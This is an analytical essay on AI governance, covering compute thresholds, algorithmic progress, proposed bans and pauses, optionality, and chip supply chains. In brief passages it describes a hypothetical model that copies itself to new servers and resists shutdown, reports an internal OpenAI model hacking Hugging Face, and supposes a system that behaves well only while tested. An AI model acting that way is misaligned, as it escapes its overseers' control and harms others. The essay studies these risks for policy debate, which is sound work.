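An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 3 × 10²¹ in three months. At that rate, a three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips, and one of 10²³ operations needs about 32. Inspectors can find a building with 32,000 chips from its power supply alone, but 32 chips would fit in a cabinet or two.

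A fixed threshold therefore fails well before the capability takes little compute to train. If governments banned runs above 10²⁵ operations, they would begin with a tenfold safety margin. The margin would last about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast rate. After that, anyone could train the dangerous model legally. To keep the margin, governments would have to cut the threshold every year to a third of its level at the slow rate, or to a sixtieth at the fast rate, and each cut would bring smaller companies and university laboratories under inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point with an example. At the slow rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors must either monitor widely from the start or keep expanding their monitoring.

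Much depends on which rate is right, and nobody knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5. The figure of 60 comes from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached a given score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. Its author expects only about 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median of 10 from a similar exercise and calls the method quite unreliable.

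Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and also estimates 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ takes three years, and at 2 times a year it takes ten. Barnett's range is therefore reasonable, though its top end deserves less weight than its bottom end.

A compute limit may also lose its effect more slowly than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. In one experiment, which Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer made training 6.3 times more efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds, much of the measured progress happened because companies kept building larger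 clusters. A ban on large runs would then slow the progress that undermines it, and a secret project with a few chips would miss most of the gains. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. And if AI systems take over AI research, progress could be much faster than any of these estimates.

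### Why it is so hard to contain a trained model

Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, because he thinks they would have little chance of controlling one once it existed. A few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train. Inspectors need to watch only a small number of enormous buildings to stop a training run, but to stop people from running a trained model, they would have to watch every small cluster in the world or find a way to check what each one is doing.

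A company can delete a model, but it can't prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy. The thousands of chips used to train a frontier model hold many copies of its weights, and developers save more during training in case something goes wrong. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use, and the developer could do this more easily than any spy. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect, because uranium moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

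So even a government that had destroyed its model would remain under suspicion. Its rivals might keep their own models as insurance, or train new ones. Barnett concludes that once a dangerous model exists, its developer would have to be under continuous surveillance, which might still come too late if a copy was already elsewhere.

Publishing the weights would make things worse, since people could run the model on hardware that nobody monitors. The worst case on his list is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. He cites a report by the American research institute RAND that considers countermeasures as extreme as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

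### Points of no return

Barnett argues that governments can't know when it will be too late to act, which makes it harder to act in time. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many. Before training a model, developers can't say exactly what it will be able to do, and they lack good tests of whether a finished model could drive dangerous AI research without human help. Imagine that a company completes a training run and discovers two months later, during routine tests, that the model can design its own successor. By then, copies have been on thousands of chips for weeks, and the point of no return, which was the training run, has passed.

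He therefore advises governments to act before the evidence is clear. The measures he proposes are much milder than a halt. Governments would find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They would encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres rather than buy chips, and limit the export of chipmaking equipment. Companies would have to report what their models can do, and American and Chinese officials would begin sharing some information. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, but he doesn't estimate them. Encouraging small customers to rent, for instance, would make them more dependent on a few large cloud companies.

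### Prohibition, legislation and a verified slowdown

Others who think time is short want governments to do more than preserve the option. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants them to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. He compared the task to saving the ozone layer in an earlier essay, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025). The comparison is encouraging because countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases responsible, and the ozone layer is recovering. But industry had substitutes for those gases, and a country that cheated gained little. Miotti could reply that superintelligence has a substitute too, because his ban would still allow AI that can't overpower humans.

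RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, by the former British defence secretary Des Browne, argues that every government should be able to support a ban because none benefits from a technology that nobody can control. This applies to governments that believe AI would be uncontrollable, but a government that expected to control it would have a strong reason to continue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the US senator announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. On Barnett's account, the pause matters at least as much as the ban, because a law that forbade only superintelligence would allow companies to build a weaker model that could automate AI research, and by then it might be too late to change course.

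OpenAI uses similar language for a milder programme. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, describes a closing window in which to establish safeguards before AI's capabilities outpace the institutions that govern it. He wants Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reports, and he wants international standards for when companies should slow down or stop. The closing window he describes is a political opportunity, and he suggests no technical point after which control is impossible. OpenAI would be subject to whatever rules emerge, so it has an interest in their details.

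Lehane is far from Barnett on open-weight models. He doesn't want safety law to become a way of restricting them, because he says most compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. Yet he also writes that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. If models at today's frontier need strong safeguards, so will the open models that reach it. His position, like Upadhyaya's, therefore makes sense only if developers test open models before release.

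The most elaborate proposal is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It presents its proposal, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how it would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and expect to find 98.5% of them. They put the chips in data centres that each side can audit, and then together raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development when systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and spend years using those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

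The two countries would have to get what they wanted from the deal within a decade or two, because it may not last longer than that. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Either country might also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. The planners think such a project would need more than a decade to succeed, but better chips and methods would make it easier over time.

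Critics have attacked the politics more than the engineering. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's advantage as containment. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is reasonable, but it makes the plan a weak guide to what is likely to happen.

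### What restraint would cost

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint and is unusually frank about its drawbacks. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says he thinks the world should be "building the brakes" so that it can slow AI development if necessary. His basic reason is that safety research takes time, and that if a new model is ready before researchers know how to make it safe, the only remedy is to wait.

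Carlsmith begins by questioning the idea that rivals can't help racing. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. He offers an example with different incentives, in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

Suppose, for illustration, that you value a surviving world led by your country at 1, one led by your rival at 0.5, and a shared one at 0.75. If your rival holds back, you get 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 by holding back too and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by racing, so you should hold back. If your rival races, you get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back and 0.35 by racing too, with an even chance of coming first, so you should race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Its outcome depends on what each side expects of the other,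 so a government that insists its rival will never hold back can cause that rival to race.

Someone who thinks a world led by the rival would be worthless might value the shared world in this example at only 0.5. Holding back together is then worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 from racing alone, and the choice is a prisoner's dilemma again. So an official can accept Carlsmith's figures for the risk of extinction and still want to race, because of how much he fears a world led by China.

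Waiting has drawbacks even if everyone cooperates. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% annual risk of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic. He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Early on, research might cut the danger by three points in a year, which would easily justify waiting. If progress later slowed to 0.2 points a year, a person who cared only about people alive today would want to go ahead, while one who gave great weight to future generations would still wait. Carlsmith rejects the demand for proof of safety before anyone proceeds, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

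He expects bigger problems in practice. A national regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors, but an international one would employ people from rival states, and its members would expect leaks. An international regulator could fairly easily order everyone to stop, but it would struggle to judge when anyone could safely start again. A system strong enough to restrain great powers could also concentrate power dangerously, particularly if it merged all AI development into one project. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states.

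Algorithmic progress limits how long a pause could last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the compute of a leader who had paused would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. To be certain that no such project existed, governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. He thinks a large coalition could restrain AI with reasonable confidence for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but doubts it could for decades. He adds that the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

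### Whether irreversibility is a reason to act early

It seems natural to infer that if an option will soon disappear for good, governments should act now to keep it. Whether they should depends on more than irreversibility. Let c be the cost of an early measure, p the chance that governments will later need to restrain AI, q the chance that the early measure makes the difference between success and failure, and L the harm that restraint would avert. The measure is worth taking if

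c < p × q × L.

Irreversibility makes q larger. If governments could regain control whenever they liked, an early measure would make almost no difference, and they might as well wait. With p at 5% and q at 10%, a measure is worth up to a two-hundredth of the harm. If the harm is anything like a nuclear war, that is easily enough to pay for a register of chips. Someone who puts p at one in a million will disagree, but mainly about how dangerous AI is rather than how long governments have to act.

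This reasoning works best for measures that are cheap and easy to undo. A government can stop keeping a register of chips, but other measures create commitments that are harder to reverse. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, which also argues for urgency, raises the concern that the EU's AI Act came too early and could tie institutions to rules that don't suit the way AI develops.

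Plan A has a more serious version of this problem. It holds back software while the world goes on building data centres, which would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, estimates in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, that burst would be 5² = 25 times faster than without the deal. In 2040 it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, and a process that might have taken a year would take less than a day.

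Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software advance slowly, again because of what people can undo. Governments can always build more data centres if they change their minds, but it would be very hard to get agreement to destroy finished ones. Barnett would presumably object that software is the part nobody can take back. Both want to avoid irreversible steps, but that principle isn't enough to decide which irreversible step is worse.

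### Deadlines that have passed

Warnings that time is running out aren't new. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) said that "the window to act is closing fast" and reported that many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to automate most software engineering in less than a year. The Centre for Future Generations said the same year that the window was narrowing rapidly. Coding agents spread very quickly in early 2026, so the technical forecast was close to correct. But in September 2026 Lehane still described the window as open, and Miotti still thought that governments could act in time.

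Sceptics have some reason to object that the chance to act is always said to be about to end. If nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, the advice to act before it arrives is equally good in any year, and no delay will prove it wrong. People who hear the warning every year will also stop listening. Some versions of the warning do give dates. Miotti wrote in 2025 that many experts expected superintelligence within five years, and Plan A assumes that it would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. If 2030 passes without it, that should count against these views of how fast AI is moving, but published model weights would be no easier to recall.

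Some options for steering AI have already been lost. In 2023, a government could still have tried to keep models as capable as GPT-4 on their makers' servers. Now anyone can download better ones. Nobody could name the day that option was lost, which supports Barnett's claim about hindsight. But no catastrophe has followed, so losing an option is not always a disaster.

Barnett avoids most of the trouble with deadlines by listing conditions instead of dates, and anyone can check whether chips are spreading or whether more companies have learned to make them. He gives no numbers, but he could say how large a training run he considers dangerous. If it were 10²⁶ operations, for example, about 32,000 untracked H100s could complete it in three months, and readers could compare that figure with estimates of how many chips smugglers have already moved.

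## The view that steering goes on throughout, and that early limits can do harm

Barnett's advice assumes that restraint will stop working at some point, even if nobody can say when. Many people who study technology doubt that such a point exists. They think societies keep correcting a technology for as long as they use it, and that a strict limit imposed too early can itself be a mistake that is hard to undo.

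### Small steps and cheap mistakes

People often cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to regulate a technology before it spreads. But Collingridge had little hope that better forecasts would help, and preferred decisions that people could easily correct once the technology's effects became known.

Genus and Stirling describe how he meant this to work. A society should keep several technical options open so that it doesn't depend on any one. It should favour technologies that tolerate error, where people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up nearly as well off as if they had chosen correctly. It should also prefer many small units to a few large ones, though this usually means giving up economies of scale.

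Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity in ten years. It can order one large power station, which will take all ten years to build, or add 100 megawatts a year in small units. If demand stops growing after five years, a region that chose small units can stop building with 500 megawatts already working, while one that chose the large station has a half-built plant that generates nothing.

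Much of this thinking came from Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who thought governments do best when they make small changes and adjust them as the people affected respond. Collingridge added that trial and error requires the groups with a stake in a technology to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling criticise him for never explaining how to decide who is affected. This gap is serious for AI, because a model's users, the workers it replaces and the people it might endanger can live on different continents.

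Collingridge also wanted scrutiny to continue long after a technology had become entrenched, even if that sometimes meant reversing a deep commitment. A hosted chatbot suits his method well because its developer can change it for a small share of users, watch what happens, and change it back.

### AI as a normal technology

Trial and error takes time, and the best-known argument that there will be enough of it is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). The paper compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone having to treat them as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict what it will be like in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it.

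Their argument depends on separating three stages that people tend to confuse. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the innovation that turns it into a product, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Diffusion comes after both, as people adopt the product and then change how they work to use it. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool still has to find out whether it works on its own patients, retrain its staff, and settle who is liable when the tool is wrong. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

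If this is right, a sudden advance in the laboratory reaches the rest of society at the speed of institutions. In a later piece called "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there is no level of capability at which sudden effects follow. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

They therefore advise governments, as the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises it, to prioritise reducing uncertainty and to rely on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks. Resilience means being able to absorb a harm whatever its source. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from AI-assisted hackers, ordinary hackers and software faults. Drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal, partly because they would concentrate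 the technology in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

The argument against early limits doesn't apply to all AI regulation. In a review for Jotwell, a site that reviews new legal scholarship, a legal scholar points out that it doesn't extend to laws about existing harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The adoption figures from the start of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well, since most firms used AI lightly and few had noticed any economic effect. But slow adoption so far is weak evidence about the next ten years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes this objection, arguing that effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long it will take AI to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing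 half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable to ubiquitous, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure. He gives a 25% chance that the delay will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

Kapoor was still presenting the theory in January 2026, when Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) announced a public conversation with him about it. The theory faced a harder test in July, when an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model did its damage from inside OpenAI, before any hospital or bank had adopted it and before the slow stages of innovation and diffusion had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the victim recovered, and that better defences are what they recommend. But the incident shows that slow adoption protects people only from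 harms that come through adoption. Adoption is also quickest in AI research, because the developers and the users are the same people.

### The case against regulating early

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, accepts that law lags behind technology but doesn't conclude that lawmakers should try to get ahead of it. In *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018), he attributes the lag partly to the public, who quickly absorb new tools and expect better ones, and partly to governments that have become less able to adapt. He favours "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new things by default. The government would enforce existing laws, such as those against fraud and negligence, and encourage voluntary standards. He worries that policies designed around the worst outcomes prevent people from ever discovering the best ones.

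Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, objects more narrowly to attempts to restrain the development of more capable models. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) agrees that a country can regulate how its employers, lenders and hospitals use AI. He complains that people who say "regulate AI" use the feasibility of regulating use to make restraining development look feasible too.

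He argues that such restraint would be almost impossible to verify. Satellites and seismometers can detect signals from plants that make nuclear weapons. A biological weapons programme leaves fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA, or a government vaccinating its own population against an obscure disease. Training a language model, he says, looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. States would therefore cheat whenever compliance became burdensome, as they have with their promises on greenhouse gases. Even an honest government would struggle to keep its promise for long, because oncologists and farmers, as well as AI companies, would be asking it to relent.

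Koonin concludes that restrictions would bind democracies, which comply in public view, but not their rivals. He calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication". He would rather have American developers keep detailed safety records that a government body could inspect, harden infrastructure against attack, and pay for research into how models work internally. He wants only narrow international agreements, such as one against AI that designs biological weapons.

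The argument about verification is weaker than he suggests. He writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory, which is true for someone adapting a published model, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips. A program for designing pathogens, which he does want to ban, would be much easier to hide. His comparison with banks is better. Bank supervisors have power because a bank can't operate without a charter and deposit insurance. An AI company that disliked its supervisor might move abroad or publish its model.

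The United States might be able to slow its AI development without losing its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they apply to slowing down rather than to a long halt. They suggest that a country can restrain its own companies to some degree without waiting for a treaty.

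### Radical optionality

A government could also decline to restrict AI now and prepare to do so later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, two legal scholars, recommend this in an essay published in April. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term and to spend very heavily on the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The online version, in which Winter and Bullock set out the argument more briefly, rests on five assumptions:

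1. There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within about ten years, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments take sensible measures.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. Because it will matter so much for national security, it will eventually need some government oversight.
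5. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The second assumption doesn't appear in the April essay, and the case for preparing doesn't depend on it, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator. The assumption does matter for the further claim that governments should do little more than prepare.

Winter and Bullock reply to Thierer that leaving AI to the market makes sense only for someone who privately doubts that AI will become very powerful. Nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, even though regulation of nuclear power may have done more harm than good. If AI comes close to nuclear weapons in military importance, governments will intervene whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government will do it clumsily. A company that fears bad regulation should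 therefore want the regulator to start learning about AI early.

Winter and Bullock also reject the precautionary principle, the idea that a risky activity should wait until someone shows it is safe. In its strict form, it would forbid every important technology. A milder form, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating, may be compatible with their view. Others argue that a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and that research would continue in authoritarian states anyway. They admit that they are relying here on a rough rule that new technologies have usually turned out well.

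They also doubt that regulators can foresee what rules a technology will need. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. More recently, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied to models costing over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock conclude that legislatures should let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can revise a definition much faster than a legislature can pass another bill.

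Most of the other powers they want are for gathering information. Companies would report on their most capable models to a government office, and auditors would later check the reports. An abandoned American rule of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Employees could warn the government of a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would fund their own testing bodies properly, share results with allies, and set security standards to protect model weights from theft. They would also pay enough to hire experts, and might keep a reserve corps from industry for emergencies. Congress would not cancel state AI laws until it had a replacement.

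Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They point to a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think officials misused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might also want those powers in a real emergency, and Winter and Bullock admit that this problem has no solution.

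They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on all this, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. But if the stakes are that high, the same 5% chance would also justify measures that slowed companies down a little, a conclusion they don't want. They can avoid it only by treating lost innovation as a harm on the same scale as a catastrophe, which relies on the second assumption again.

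Optionality also does more to preserve the government's ability to decide than to preserve the options it would decide between. Several of the changes on Barnett's list would remove options no matter how well informed the regulator was. For instance, Winter and Bullock propose protecting model weights from theft, but they don't propose a power to stop a company from publishing its own weights.

Still, the general idea has support from people who disagree about much else. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Writing for IFP in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan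 likewise recommend "low-regret" measures that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown.

### Whether a pause could become permanent

Some opponents of a pause argue that the pause itself could be hard to reverse. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that only the falling price of computing and the growth of investment drive AI forward. Investment depends on momentum, and if a pause broke it, investors would leave and be hard to win back. A pause would therefore probably mean an "AI winter", the field's name for the periods when its funding dried up.

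The essay cites the recent panic over Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. By then the shares were nearly 50% below their peak, according to The National's *LLMs are so last year* (2026). Jack Hidary, the founder of the AI company SandboxAQ, told the newspaper that rising interest rates and year-end selling had also contributed, and that businesses remained committed to AI. He has an interest in saying so, but a fall with several causes is poor evidence of the effect of any one of them.

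There is better evidence that a sudden halt would be expensive. The investor Steve Eisman expects companies to spend at least $850 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which he thinks accounts for half or more of American economic growth. He believes a complete stop would immediately push the United States into recession, according to IBTimes UK's *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%*. Lenders are already nervous, and the yield on one bond issued by CoreWeave, which borrows to build data centres, approached 18% in late November.

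A recession is a good reason to avoid an abrupt halt, but it doesn't follow that AI would never recover. Suppose that investment stopped growing and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years. Developers would then need about 13 years to get a hundred times more compute for the same money. But wolajacy's two forces leave out better methods. If these cut the compute needed to a third each year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, the combined gain is about 4.2 times a year, and a hundredfold gain takes

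log 100 ÷ log 4.2 ≈ 3.2 years.

The actual time would be longer, because investors fund much of the research and some of its gains depend on ever larger training runs. A pause that also restricted research would lengthen it further. But the finished models, chips and published methods would still exist when the pause ended.

Investment can also return after a pause. The LessWrong post *Financial costs of an AI pause* argues that money leaving AI would move to its next-best use rather than disappear, and that nothing would prevent it from moving back. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who thinks limits on spending are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom".

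In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once stopped, would never restart. She compares it to the fear of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can't get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it.

The 35-year gap in American reactor building is the best precedent for wolajacy's argument. It is a better one than Nvidia's shares because it happened without a ban. But nuclear power had cheap substitutes and slow returns, so AI's investors would have more reason to come back after a pause, unless the rules that replaced it made new models as slow and expensive to build as reactors.

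The philosopher Nick Bostrom also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, which stands for ordinary death from age and disease. On his models, people alive today should often accept a high chance of catastrophe rather than wait long. But he deliberately counts only people who already exist, and the answer can change for someone who also cares about future generations, as it can with Carlsmith's estimates.

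The claim that a pause equals an AI winter fits an open-ended legal ban much better than it fits the pauses that Irving and Lifland describe. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training, moves the staff to safety research and products, and starts again if its competitors don't follow. Investors would still have a business to own, and the company would still have its researchers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, but he too would resume if China refused a deal.

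### The cost of a two-year wait

If early rules are often bad, it is natural to wait until lawmakers know more, but the technology changes while they wait. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon: the length of task, in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published in November, it reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a two-year legislative process, that rate would multiply it by

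2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100.

The best public models had reached about 27 hours. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. So legislators might start by hearing evidence about software that can do a few days' work unaided, and by the time they pass a law, software might be able to do a long project. This result depends heavily on the growth rate. In early 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of seven months, which would give about elevenfold growth over two years, and neither rate is guaranteed to last.

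The hundredfold figure doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that fails half the time is of limited use to an employer or a criminal. Harm also needn't grow in proportion to ability. It might stay close to zero until a model can carry out every step of an attack, and then rise quickly.

The figure also doesn't measure adoption. Over eight months of 2026, the share of large American firms using AI rose from around 30% to around 40%. At METR's rate, the time horizon would have grown nearly fivefold in the same period. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a share can't go above 100%, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use lags far behind invention.

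How much harm waiting does therefore depends on what the law is for. A rule about chatbots in hospitals can take two years, because hospitals will change only moderately in the meantime and legislators will learn from the ones that adopt early. A rule about training new models, or about what developers do with them internally, has to keep up with the models. Two years is probably too long unless an agency already has the staff and legal authority to act sooner, as Winter and Bullock want.

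### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Trial and error works because people survive the errors and learn from them. Imagine that each new frontier model carries a 1% chance of a disaster from which humanity can't recover. The chance of getting through 20 models is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

Now suppose that each model also causes smaller accidents, and that what developers learn from them halves the risk with each new model. The total risk over all 20 models is only about 2%. The numbers are invented, but the disagreement is over whether small accidents come first and teach something useful about large ones, as people who trust trial and error believe.

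The July break-in is evidence for this view, since it was a serious failure that everyone could still investigate and respond to. But people would learn much less from it about a system that recognised when they were testing it and behaved well until they could no longer stop it.

Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that experience will settle such questions in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the figure is imprecise and reflects how many basic disputes remain open. Since he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, he wants development paused now. A reader who puts the risk far lower can still accept his point that waiting for evidence doesn't help if it will arrive only with the disaster.

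According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge said that people in this situation should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. His rule allows a company to release a hosted model to a few customers and then to more. It counts against publishing the weights of a model whose dangers nobody has tested, and against building a system that its makers might be unable to switch off. It also counts against a permanent worldwide ban, though a ban would be easier to reverse than the other two.

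## Whether chips, models and methods can still be controlled

Collingridge's advice is useful only to people who know which steps they can reverse. In AI, that depends largely on who has the chips, how soon capable models become free to download, and how fast better methods reduce the need for computing power, all of which researchers can measure. Barnett fears that control over all of this is slipping away, while Koonin doubts that governments could ever verify limits on training. The measurements show that a few companies and governments still largely control chips, but that nobody controls models once their makers have published them.

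### Who makes the chips and who has them

The standard argument for governing AI through its chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The argument is that chips are easier to control than data, methods and trained models because chips are physical objects, while the rest is information that people can copy for almost nothing. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count the chips a company has, and very few firms can make them.

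A few companies still dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, according to Epoch AI. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

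China is trying to replace foreign chips but remains far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary of the group's findings, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. But a few per cent of Nvidia's output is probably enough for several frontier training runs, so the countries that control the supply chain can slow China's AI development but not stop it.

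Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production figures to find out where finished chips go. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In a May 2025 count, Epoch AI put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, but that count covered known clusters rather than all chips.

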